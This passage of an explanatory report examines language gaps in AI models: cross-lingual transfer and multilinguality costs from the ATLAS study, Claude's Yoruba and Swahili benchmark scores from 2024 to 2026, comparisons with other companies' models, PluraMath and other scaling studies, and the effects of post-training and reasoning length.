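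However, the science test may overstate it. Jeha and colleagues had no suitable test written in Arabic, so they translated an American one by machine. Training on a lot of English prepares a model well for such questions, but less well for questions about Sudanese land law or local names for plants. A lower loss would not guarantee that the model could write a usable answer on these topics.

### Which languages help each other

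Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by comparing two models with 2 billion parameters. They trained one on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, and the other on equal parts of the target language and a partner language until it matched the first model's loss in the target language. If the partner makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the pair scores zero. The score is positive if the bilingual model needs fewer tokens and negative if it needs more. At +0.5, it would need 63 billion.

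English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. In a Google blog post also called *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) suggest that English, French and Spanish help many languages because their web text is plentiful, varied and of good quality. Closely related languages also made good partners. Swedish and German helped Norwegian most, and Indonesian helped Malay.

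Pairs of languages that share a script or language family generally scored higher, and sharing a script made more difference. The researchers think this is because such languages have many tokens in common. But the average score was negative even for pairs with the same script, at −0.23, compared with −0.39 for those with different scripts. These averages mean that the bilingual model needed about 12% and 20% more text in the target language, respectively, than a model trained on that language alone.

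These averages are consistent with the Arabic and German experiments. The ATLAS score counts every token equally, so text in a partner language has to be about as useful as the additional target-language text it displaces. But for a developer who has run out of new Arabic text, the alternative to English is training on the same Arabic text for the twentieth time.

Help in one direction also doesn't guarantee help in the other. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11, or practically none. Related languages with the same script, such as French and Spanish, helped each other about equally. Chinese and Persian were one of the most lopsided pairs.

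Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language in the study, including Hindi. Speakers of everyday Urdu and Hindi can understand each other, but Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Script may therefore be a large part of the problem, and if so, converting text from one script to the other before training might help. Longpre and colleagues didn't test this.

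The scores for small languages are also much less certain than those for large ones. The researchers trained bilingual models only for pairs among ten widely written languages, which included English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi but not Urdu or Pashto. They estimated the other pairs' scores with a statistical model, based on how further training in one language changed a multilingual model's loss in others. The estimates matched the measured pairs well (R² of 0.85), but all those pairs were between languages with plenty of text.

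Scores here also rose as models grew, and languages that interfered with each other in small models did so less in larger ones. This directly supports the idea that larger models have room for more languages, though the improvement mostly brought bad scores closer to zero.

MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) is a free table of the scores, licensed for commercial use. A university that wants to train a model for one language can use it to look up promising partner languages without paying for hundreds of training runs.

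### What it costs to cover more languages

To measure the curse of multilinguality, Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. They added the number of languages, K, to the formula:

L = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

Here D is the amount of text in each language. The curse is mild in these experiments. The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so the penalty for limited model size grows slowly as more languages share the same parameters. The fitted value of ψ is −0.04, so the penalty for scarce text shrinks slightly as languages are added, because text in one language helps the model learn others. Going from one language to 50, with the same model size and the same text per language, multiplies the size penalty by 1.54 and the data penalty by 0.86.

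A developer who adds languages needs a larger model and more text in total to keep the loss in each language unchanged. If the number of languages grows by a factor of r, the minimum compute needed grows by a factor of r^0.97.

| Number of languages | Parameters | Text per language | Total text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.18 times | 0.83 times | 1.66 times | 1.96 times |
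| Four times as many | 1.4 times | 0.68 times | 2.74 times | 3.8 times |

Compute grows almost in proportion to the number of languages because two effects nearly cancel. When the number of languages quadruples, each language needs 32% less text because of transfer from the others. But the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters, so each token takes 1.4 times as much compute. Together, these effects reduce the compute per language by only about 4%.

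By this measure, training one large model takes almost as much compute as training several smaller ones. Four models of the original size, each trained for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute instead of 3.8. The separate models would also use less compute per answer, since each answer would involve fewer parameters. However, they wouldn't learn from the other groups' text, and the formula doesn't measure that loss.

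The near-proportional increase in compute also depends on the assumption that every language gets an equal share of training, which isn't how companies train. If a developer has 15 trillion tokens and adds 50 languages with a billion tokens each, the total grows by only 0.3%. The developer might want a slightly larger model to make room, but nothing close to double the compute. The formula gives the compute needed to treat languages equally, which is far more than including them requires.

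For many languages, no amount of money would buy equal treatment in this sense. Longpre and colleagues ignored repetition when they fitted the coverage formula, so it counts the thousandth pass over a Swahili text as if the text were new. A naive extrapolation from 50 languages to 7,000 gives about 120 times the compute and a model little more than three times as large, but most of those languages don't have enough text for that much training.

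In the experiments, models with a multilingual tokenizer and multilingual training text needed more compute to reach a given loss than models built for one language, and the difference was largest for English. Companies whose customers mostly write in English therefore have a reason to keep other languages' share of the training text small.

Other researchers disagree about whether the curse matters. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, a 2025 study of models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, increased the number of training languages from 25 to 400 and found no significant curse, as long as each language had enough tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) argues that cleaning each language's text carefully can remove much of the interference that scaling-law studies attribute to model size. The paper comes from a company that specialises in preparing training data and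 therefore has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Theory also suggests that the penalty may be avoidable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of the internal space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would therefore take the same extra capacity as going from 100 to 1,000. The paper still finds the penalty in real models, and its severity varies with data, compute and the method of testing. Better training might therefore reduce the penalty without larger models, though the proof doesn't show how.

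### Starting from an existing model

A developer who cares about only one language can train a new model from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 2 billion parameters. The existing model performed better at first, but the new one overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't explain why, but it may be because the new model had all its parameters available for one language from the beginning.

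Underrepresented languages have too little text to reach this crossover point. Even the lower figure of 144 billion tokens would take 187 passes over the Swahili text in MADLAD-400, well past the point where repetition stops helping. Hindi would need 18 passes. The exact range would change with the model's size and the languages it was already trained on, but a developer with a billion tokens of text should almost always adapt an existing model, as the projects for Chichewa and Māori did.

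The developer can also enlarge the existing model while adapting it. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary continued pretraining, starting from English models and using the same data and compute for both. Enlarging the model worked better, especially for languages with more text. For languages with little text, it helped to enlarge the model on English first and then train it on the new language.

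## Claude's scores in Yoruba and Swahili, 2024 to 2026

ATLAS measured loss, not the ability to answer questions, and commercial models are probably much larger than the ones it studied. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, publishes its models' test scores in 15 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Between 2024 and 2026, Claude's best scores in both languages rose almost to the English level. This is the strongest evidence that the language gap can narrow in the most capable models.

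The scores come from two versions of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test with four-option questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to medicine and law. Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* gives its current models' results on Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages. Anthropic's oldest table, which includes its 2024 models, and the next one, with its 2025 models, use questions that professional translators put into 14 languages. Each figure below is a percentage of the same model's English score. Extended reasoning means the model could work through a question at length before answering.

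| Model | Year | Test | Extended reasoning | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 2024 | MMLU | No | 94.6 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 2024 | MMLU | No | 96.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | MMLU | Yes | 96.4 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | MMLU | Yes | 98.2 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 2025 | MMLU | Yes | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
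| Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | Yes | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | Yes | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | Yes | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | Yes | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Scores in Yoruba improved most because they started lowest. Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line of models, rose from 46.1% to 87.0% in Yoruba in about two years, but by only 3.5 points in Spanish. Fable 5.2 scores higher in Yoruba, relative to English, than any of the 2025 models did in Spanish.

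Newer models did not always score higher, though. Sonnet 4 followed Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, and both used extended reasoning, but the Swahili score fell from 89.2% to 87.1% and the Yoruba score stayed about the same.

Anthropic sells all four 2026 models, at prices that rise from Haiku to Fable. Each step up in price roughly halves the gap between a model's Yoruba and English scores. Haiku 5.5 scores 13.0% lower in Yoruba than in English, Sonnet 5.5 6.4%, Opus 5.5 3.7% and Fable 5.2 1.5%. The Spanish gap shrinks at a similar rate but is only 1.9% with Haiku 5.5, so a Spanish speaker loses little by choosing the cheapest model. A Yoruba speaker has to pay for Fable 5.2 to get a gap that small.

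### Why the scores don't isolate the effect of compute

The more expensive models are probably larger, and if so, the pattern across the price range fits Hooker's argument that extra size helps most with whatever the training data underrepresents. But Anthropic keeps the relevant details secret. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5, an earlier model in the Fable line.

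The training data may have changed as much as the models' size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but does not state how much of it is in Yoruba. On a help page, Anthropic says only that Claude has had the most training in English.

Anthropic is also continuing research to close the gap in low-resource languages directly, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May. A developer can add Yoruba training text, or give existing text more weight, without making the model larger.

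Small models can also learn from large ones. Enis and Hopkins (2024) had Claude 3 Opus produce synthetic translations between Yoruba and English, then trained a conventional translation system on them. That system matched or beat strong existing ones. Anthropic may be improving Haiku's Yoruba similarly, by training it on output from its bigger models.

The system card for Opus 4.8 also gives Global-MMLU scores for two older models, which make it harder to attribute Claude's gains to model size alone. In Yoruba, Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.8% of its English score and Opus 4.7 reached 88.8%. Haiku 5.5, from a cheaper line, now reaches 87.0%. Unless Anthropic has made Haiku much larger, most of its improvement over Sonnet 4.6 must come from better data, better training methods or longer reasoning.

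Longer reasoning adds test-time compute, which is compute used to answer questions rather than to train the model. The 2024 models wrote out some steps before answering but did not have extended reasoning. Sonnet 3.5 v2 scored 64.9% in Yoruba, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 76.7% with extended reasoning. The Spanish score rose by only 0.7 points. Reasoning at length may let a model work out a question it only half understands, perhaps by translating it into English first. It doesn't make up for knowing too little of the language, since Haiku 4.5 also had extended reasoning and scored only 52.7% in Yoruba. Anthropic ran the 2026 models at their highest effort setting, which many users would avoid because longer reasoning costs more.

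The switch to Global-MMLU is a further complication, because none of the models in these tables has a score on both tests. The nearest thing to a comparison is between two successive Sonnet models:

| Model | Test | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | MMLU | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Global-MMLU | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 96.9 | 93.6 |

When the test changed, scores barely moved in Swahili and rose by four points in Yoruba. The bigger increase came later, between two models given the same test. The new test could be slightly easier in Yoruba, but that probably doesn't explain most of the progress. Opus also improved on Global-MMLU. Opus 4.8's Yoruba score was 90.9% of its English score, and Opus 5.5's was 96.3%, although differences in reasoning effort may account for part of the increase.

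### What a score of 98.5% means

Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba suggests that the gap with English has almost closed. *Multilingual support* does not include the English scores behind the percentages, but if Fable 5.2 answers 95% of the questions correctly in English, it answers 93.6% correctly in Yoruba, which is about 1.3 errors in Yoruba for each error in English. For Haiku 5.5, the ratio of errors is probably above two.

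The test may be too easy to show the full gap between English and other languages. In May 2026, the five models in the Opus 4.8 system card all scored between 91.8% and 94.3% in English. Some MMLU questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so even a perfect model would lose points. When models stop improving in English because the only questions they still miss are flawed, their scores in other languages catch up whether or not the difference in ability is shrinking.

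Guessing inflates the low scores. If Haiku 3.5 got 80% of the questions right in English, its Yoruba score of 46.1% relative to English means it got about 37% right, and random guessing would get 25%. So it could hardly use Yoruba, and the later improvement was larger than the percentages suggest.

Anthropic also leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score, but that matters for Fable 5.2 in Yoruba, where the gap is only 1.5%. In the worst case, 1.7% of the Yoruba questions and none of the English ones were left out, and the model would have got all the missing questions wrong. Its Yoruba score would then be 96.8% instead of 98.5%.

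The models may also have seen the questions during training. Enis and Hopkins found evidence that this had happened with Claude 3 Opus and FLORES-200, a public translation test. The model still translated well from low-resource languages into English on new tests they wrote, so having seen FLORES-200 didn't account for its ability. MMLU has been public since 2020 and Global-MMLU since 2024. A model that had memorized the answers in Yoruba would score higher without understanding Yoruba any better.

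### How other companies' models compare

Anthropic ran Global-MMLU on its own models and on models from OpenAI and Google for the Opus 4.8 system card. The figures here are percentages of correct answers, not percentages of the English score.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 89.2 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
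| 14 mid-resource languages | 88.2 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 79.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Swahili | 83.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Yoruba | 76.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 88.4 |
| Igbo | 71.9 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Kyrgyz | 81.4 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.1 |

Opus 4.8 scores 1.1 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 in English and 8.2 points higher in the low-resource languages, so someone who tested them only in English would see little reason to pay for Opus. Greater room for improvement in the low-resource languages explains only part of the difference, since Opus makes 39% fewer errors than Sonnet in those languages and 13% fewer in English. But some of the remaining English errors may be faults in the test, and Opus 4.8 is also the newer model.

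All three companies' models do worst in underrepresented languages, but not in the same ones. Opus 4.8 scores lowest in Igbo, GPT-5.4 in Yoruba and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Kyrgyz. Opus and GPT-5.4 are level in Swahili and 3.5 points apart in Igbo. If total compute were all that mattered, the models would probably have the same weak languages, so the differences more likely come from each company's training data. Gemini had the smallest average gap but still made twice as many errors in Yoruba as in English.

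In Anthropic's later averages, the models still rank in order of price. The Fable 5.1 system card, from September 2026, reports averages over the 42 languages of 94.0% for Fable 5.1, 92.5% for Opus 5 and 89.0% for Sonnet 5. A ten-point drop in Yoruba would lower a model's average by only 0.24 points.

OpenAI published a similar comparison two years earlier in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The company and its collaborators tested four models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in English and five African languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English and three of the African languages.

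| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 76.9 | 58.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 65.8 |

GPT-4 answered almost 90% of the questions correctly in English but did little better than guessing in Hausa and Yoruba. GPT-4o mini, a newer and much cheaper model, beat it easily in both languages, though not in Swahili. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, but GPT-4o mini is presumably far smaller than GPT-4, so its advantage must come from better data or training. The full GPT-4o still beat the mini version by 22 points in Yoruba, although the two were less than a point apart in English.

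OpenAI made less progress on the gap the following year. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the translation trade press, reports the company's results for GPT-5 on MMLU in 13 languages. The version of GPT-5 that reasons at length was only marginally better than o3, an older reasoning model, in Swahili and Yoruba. Another version, GPT-5-main, was slightly worse than o3 in all 13.

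### What the tests leave out

On Global-MMLU, a model reads a question in Yoruba and picks a letter. It can reason in English, using facts it learned from English text, much as the Arabic models trained by Jeha and colleagues seem to have done with science. A model might therefore score 98.5% and still write Yoruba that a native speaker finds awkward. Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice tests "may not capture real-world fluency, grammar, or cultural awareness". The scores also don't measure speech, since the models in Anthropic's system cards produce only text.

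MMLU was written in English, and its Yoruba translation still has questions about American law and history. Anthropic has used two other tests that come closer to measuring local knowledge. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, INCLUDE takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. MILU covers ten Indian languages and English. Opus 4.8 averaged 87.6% on INCLUDE, compared with 90.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages don't show how a model does in a particular language. Anthropic left INCLUDE out of the multilingual tests in its Fable 5.1 card.

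Yoruba is also far from the hardest language for a model. All 12 low-resource languages in Global-MMLU have millions of speakers, and Opus 4.8 did worse in Igbo than in Yoruba. The test does not cover Māori or Inuktitut. A model that performs adequately in Yoruba may still fail in a language with a hundredth as much text.

### Who paid for the improvement

Anthropic paid to train these models with money from investors and from customers who mostly write in larger languages. The improvement in Yoruba is a by-product of that spending and of any work the company has done on the language. Yoruba speakers pay when they use a model, and the model with the smallest language gap costs the most per token.

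Anthropic owns the models and decides how long to offer them. It has already marked Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as deprecated, meaning it has withdrawn them or plans to. A clinic that has checked one of these models in Yoruba has to check the replacement too, because a newer model can score lower, as Sonnet 4 did in Swahili compared with Sonnet 3.7. Outsiders can keep some of the tests and run them on later models, because OpenAI and its collaborators released their translated science questions and a new reading test on Hugging Face.

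## PluraMath and other tests of whether larger models have smaller gaps

Anthropic's scores leave the effect of a model's size unclear, and they come from a multiple-choice test. Mathematics problems demand more because the model has to work out an answer and write it down. The usual multilingual test of this kind is MGSM, a set of 250 school word problems professionally translated into other languages, but it has become too easy. The evaluation company Vals AI has archived its MGSM ranking, on which the top models are nearly level and cheap models do about as well as expensive ones. *Mind the Gap… or Not?* (2025) reports that translation errors and scoring details can also distort the gaps that such tests measure.

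Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *PluraMath*, with more careful translations. They started with PolyMath, a 2025 collection of 500 problems at four levels, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and machine-translated it into 18 languages they consider underrepresented. Native speakers with degrees in computer science or mathematics then checked the translations, revising fewer than ten problems in Hindi but all 500 in Uzbek and Kazakh. Without these checks, the test would partly have measured how good the translation software was in each language.

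The 18 "underrepresented" languages range from Hindi, Polish and Czech, which have plenty of text online, to Upper and Lower Sorbian, two Slavic languages of eastern Germany with about 20,000 speakers between them. Only six fall into the lower two of the researchers' four classes of language resources: Amharic, Odia, Tatar, Chuvash and the two Sorbian languages. Amharic is the only one of the 18 from sub-Saharan Africa.

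### What PluraMath found

The researchers tested 27 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They date from 2025 and the first half of 2026. The smallest has 0.8 billion parameters, and the largest are commercial models of undisclosed size. The score gives the hardest problems eight times the weight of the easiest, so a model that solved all of the easiest problems and no others would score 6.7%.

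Models scored an average of 2.15 points lower in the 18 languages than in four high-resource ones, including English. The difference was only 0.67 points in Greek and Polish but 4.86 in Amharic and Chuvash. These four models show how it varied:

| Model | Year | High-resource languages | Underrepresented languages | Gap in points | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 40% |
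| Ministral 3 8B | 2025 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2026 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 16.2 | 15.7 | 0.5 | 97% |

The larger models in this table have smaller gaps, which fits the pattern that Hämmerl and colleagues report. Small models often performed inconsistently across the two groups of languages, while large recent ones, especially GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were much more consistent. However, the gap in points is a poor guide when scores are this low. OLMo and Ministral lose about the same number of points, but that is more than half of OLMo's score and only a quarter of Ministral's.

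The scores are low mainly because the researchers capped each response at 2,000 tokens, and many models were still working when they reached the cap. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a final answer in the required format to only about a quarter of the problems and scored about 6%. Qwen3.5 35B probably ran out of tokens more often than Ministral 3 8B, which has less than a quarter of its parameters. Qwen almost certainly isn't worse at mathematics. GPT-5.4 avoided the problem by answering in fewer than 400 tokens on average.

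The limit can even reverse the usual order of languages. In trial runs, Qwen3 235B solved 93% of the easiest problems in both English and Russian. At the next level it solved 3% in English and 10% in Russian, and its overall score was also lower in English. This doesn't mean the model understands Russian better. PluraMath therefore shows that a gap persists when models have to answer quickly, but it can't show how the gap would change with size if every model had time to finish.

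The 2,000-token limit probably also makes the gap look larger in some languages. Problems in Hindi, Odia and Amharic took noticeably more tokens than the same problems in English with the tokenizer the researchers used to compare lengths. A model that reasons in Amharic can therefore fit fewer steps within the limit.

The measured gap also depends heavily on which languages are tested. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were among the most consistent across languages in PluraMath, but it did badly in Yoruba on Anthropic's own tests. Gaps may also be smaller in mathematics than in other subjects, because the formulas are the same in every language and sometimes contain most of the problem.

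### The link with following instructions

Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that good results correlate mainly with a model's general ability to follow instructions. They also found that larger models consistently did better, and with shorter reasoning. Larger models may simply be better at following instructions.

Part of the link also comes from how the test is scored. The scoring program reads only the text inside a box that the model has to put around its final answer. A model that reaches the right number but omits the box, or runs out of tokens before producing it, gets no credit. A measure based on whether the model used the box would therefore rise and fall with the score even if instruction-following had no effect on mathematical ability.

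Translation skill correlated moderately with mathematical accuracy (0.45). The researchers also tried telling models to reason in English, and translating the problems back into a high-resource language before asking. Neither made much difference for most models. If poor understanding of the question were the main obstacle, translating it should have helped more, although the small translation model may have introduced its own errors.

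PluraMath was cheap to make. The machine translation cost about $75, and the researchers estimated that running the large and medium-sized models cost $962. The native speakers did the most valuable work without pay, most of them in return for authorship. The European Research Council and the Czech education ministry funded some of the research. The test is free for anyone to use, including the companies whose models it measures.

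### How a gap can widen while every language improves

A larger model can do better in every language and still have a wider gap between languages. In the invented example below, a model always scores as well in Language A as a model a tenth of its size scores in English. Scores in Language B start at the same level as in Language A, but the training text soon runs short. The scores are percentages of correct answers on questions whose answers a model can't guess.

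| Parameters | English | Language A | Gap for A | Language B | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 billion | 60 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| 100 billion | 85 | 60 | 25 | 42 | 43 |
| 1 trillion | 95 | 85 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Language A is always one step behind English, but its gap first widens and then narrows. English scores improve fastest in the middle of the range, after which few questions are left to get right and Language A can catch up. Speakers of Language B also benefit from scaling, because its score rises fivefold, but its gap with English more than doubles. Scarce text has this effect in the ATLAS formula, where a larger model can't reduce the penalty for having too little data.

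Among models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, the gaps for the two languages are nearly indistinguishable. A researcher who tested only these models would see both gaps widen and couldn't tell that one would almost close in larger models.

Hausa scores on OpenAI's science questions have followed a pattern like Language A's. The gap with English grew from 54 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 61 with GPT-4, although GPT-4 did slightly better in Hausa, and then fell to 19 with GPT-4o. Those models differed in more than size, but anyone who compared only the first two would have concluded that Hausa speakers were falling further behind as models improved.

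### Comparing sizes within a model family

In *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on a wider range of abilities, including instruction-following, reasoning, programming and the use of long documents. They machine-translated the tasks from English into 16 other languages, and three native speakers worked on each item independently. They concluded that the gaps between languages "cannot be bridged by simply scaling up model size".

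This conclusion is compatible with gaps that shrink as models grow, as long as they don't disappear. *BenchMAX* appeared in February 2025, so it can't include the models behind the later improvement in Claude's Yoruba scores. Its estimates of how large the gaps are may well be out of date, though its conclusion about model size may still hold.

*The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of size more carefully. It tested three families of open models, XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, with between 560 million and 7.5 billion parameters. Within each family, models of every size had trained on the same text. The tests covered 204 languages, most of which were not listed as training languages. The models had to sort sentences into seven topics, such as health or travel, and translate sentences into English.

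When the models had to sort sentences by topic without seeing any examples, scores barely changed as the number of parameters grew more than twelvefold. Larger models did clearly better once the prompt included two examples of each topic. They apparently had abilities that didn't show until the examples made the task clear.

In translation, only BLOOMZ clearly improved with size. Unlike BLOOM and XGLM, it had further training to follow instructions. It improved both in languages in its training data and in other languages, but a large gap remained between the two groups.

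A language's overall supply of text and other resources predicted the scores better than its share of a model's training data did. Pokharel and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that the lists of training languages are incomplete, since web text labelled as one language often contains bits of others.

These results are probably weak evidence about current models. The three model families date from about 2022 and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers now use. All three are also in the range where the invented languages A and B look alike. A current model of the same size would probably do much better at both tasks, even without examples.

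### A case where the larger model did worse

The clearest example of a gap that grew with model size comes from models that connect words with pictures. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) tested two such models on 210 photographs of street scenes, using 11 words, such as "car", "bicycle" and "traffic light", in 13 languages. Given a word, each model marks the parts of the photograph that match the word. The researchers compared the area marked for a word in a language such as Basque with the area marked for the English word, and scored the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical areas).

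With the smaller model, three languages that the researchers class as low-resource (Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish) scored an average of 0.114 lower than the better-represented ones. With the larger model, the gap was 0.143. The larger model has about seven times as many parameters for processing images, and more for processing text too, so the study can't show which increase widened the gap.

The three languages did not move together:

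| Language | Change in score with the larger model |
|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.039 |
| Arabic | +0.033 |
| Basque | −0.056 |
| Luxembourgish | −0.076 |

The average for the three low-resource languages fell by 0.033, slightly more than the gap grew, so the average for the other languages must have hardly changed. This gap widened because Basque and Luxembourgish got worse, whereas in the invented example every language improved.

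de Curtò and colleagues suggest that Basque and Luxembourgish suffer from too little training text, which a larger model doesn't fix, while Arabic and Chinese suffer from the way the tokenizer cuts up their words, which a larger model can partly overcome. This is plausible, but four languages are too few to establish it. Each language's result also rests on only 11 words, so one ambiguous translation could shift it noticeably, however many photographs the researchers used.

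The score measures agreement with English, not accuracy. If the larger model marks cars more precisely in English, its Basque results could agree less with its English ones even if it finds cars in Basque as well as the smaller model does. Both models were also trained on a 2022 image collection. The chatbots people now use to ask about pictures work differently and were trained on far more text, so they may not share this weakness.

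The failure would be hard for users to notice. With the larger model, the strongest match in the picture was on average 94% as strong as in English, even when it was in the wrong place. A driver-assistance system that ignored weak matches would therefore let most of these errors through.

### Adding languages instead of parameters

Developers usually finish a model with post-training, in which they train it on examples of the tasks it should perform. These examples are mostly in English. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding other languages at this stage. Most of the work took place at Amazon. They did 220 training runs on five open models from 2025 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

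The models learned either to solve school mathematics problems or to turn a user's request into a command for another program. The training data contained the same examples translated into each language, so adding a language did not remove any English examples. Compared with training on English alone, adding one language typically raised accuracy in that language by 8.4 percentage points in mathematics and 9.3 in writing commands. Accuracy also rose in other languages, by 1.6 and 3.4 points, and in English, by 3.4 and 0.9.

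As the number of training languages rose to ten, low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali generally kept improving while high-resource ones levelled off, so the gap narrowed without a larger model. Only the smallest model began to get worse on the command task, after four or five languages. This supports the view that small models lack the capacity for many languages, though a model with 1.7 billion parameters was already large enough to avoid the decline.

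The researchers also estimated the separate effects of model size and training language across all their runs. Ten times as many parameters was associated with about 30 percentage points more accuracy, and including the tested language in post-training with about 9 points more. By that estimate, adding a language in post-training raises accuracy about as much as doubling the model's size. A model twice as large costs roughly twice as much to run for every question, whereas the developer translates the training examples only once.

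The estimate assumes that size helps every language equally, so it can't show whether larger models had smaller gaps. Adding a language also increased the total number of examples, so some of the improvement may come from more training of any kind. Languages unlike those in the training mixture, such as Telugu, gained less from the other languages than Spanish or Japanese did. Post-training can teach a model to use the Swahili it has already learned, but 10,000 translated mathematics problems can't supply everything missing from its earlier training.

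Newer versions of both model families have since come out and may need this extra training less. The result is still the most useful one here for a small developer, who can't enlarge a commercial model but can afford to translate some examples.

### Whether more time to think helps

Test-time compute is another way to improve a model without enlarging it. The model can write out more steps, check its work, or produce several answers and choose the best. Longer reasoning seems to have helped Claude much more in Yoruba than in Spanish.

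More reasoning helps only if the model can finish within the length limit. Hämmerl and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, on the English problems at three levels of reasoning effort, with the same length limit. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Reasoning effort | Easiest problems | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
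| Low | 79.2 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 13.6 | 25.2 |
| Medium | 77.6 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 9.6 | 24.6 |
| High | 83.2 | 32.0 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

High effort helped a little with the easiest problems but cut the score on hard ones by more than half, presumably because the model reached the token limit before it had an answer. A model that reasons in the user's language would reach the limit even sooner in languages that need more tokens for the same text.

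Native speakers who read a sample of the reasoning found that most models often avoided this by switching to English, and that the reasoning was less coherent in underrepresented languages. In *MMATH*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, on 374 problems in ten languages. Its scores differed widely between languages, and it sometimes answered in the wrong language. A correct explanation in English is of little use to a student who reads only Thai, though newer models may have largely overcome this problem.

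A correct answer may also come from poor reasoning. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a study of 65,000 pieces of reasoning on Global-MMLU, the test used for Claude's latest scores. The reasoning failed to support the model's answer at least twice as often in languages with non-Latin scripts as in languages with Latin scripts. In low-resource languages, models often reached the right answer through incoherent steps. That may not matter to someone who wants only the answer, but a pupil learning the method or a nurse checking a calculation needs the steps to be right as well.

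Reasoning also changes who pays. A company pays to train a larger model once, although the model then costs more to run. Extra reasoning tokens add to the cost of every question, and the company usually bills the customer for them. If a model needs more of these tokens in Amharic than in English to reach the same answer, Amharic speakers pay the difference each time they use it.

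## What African-language users pay per token

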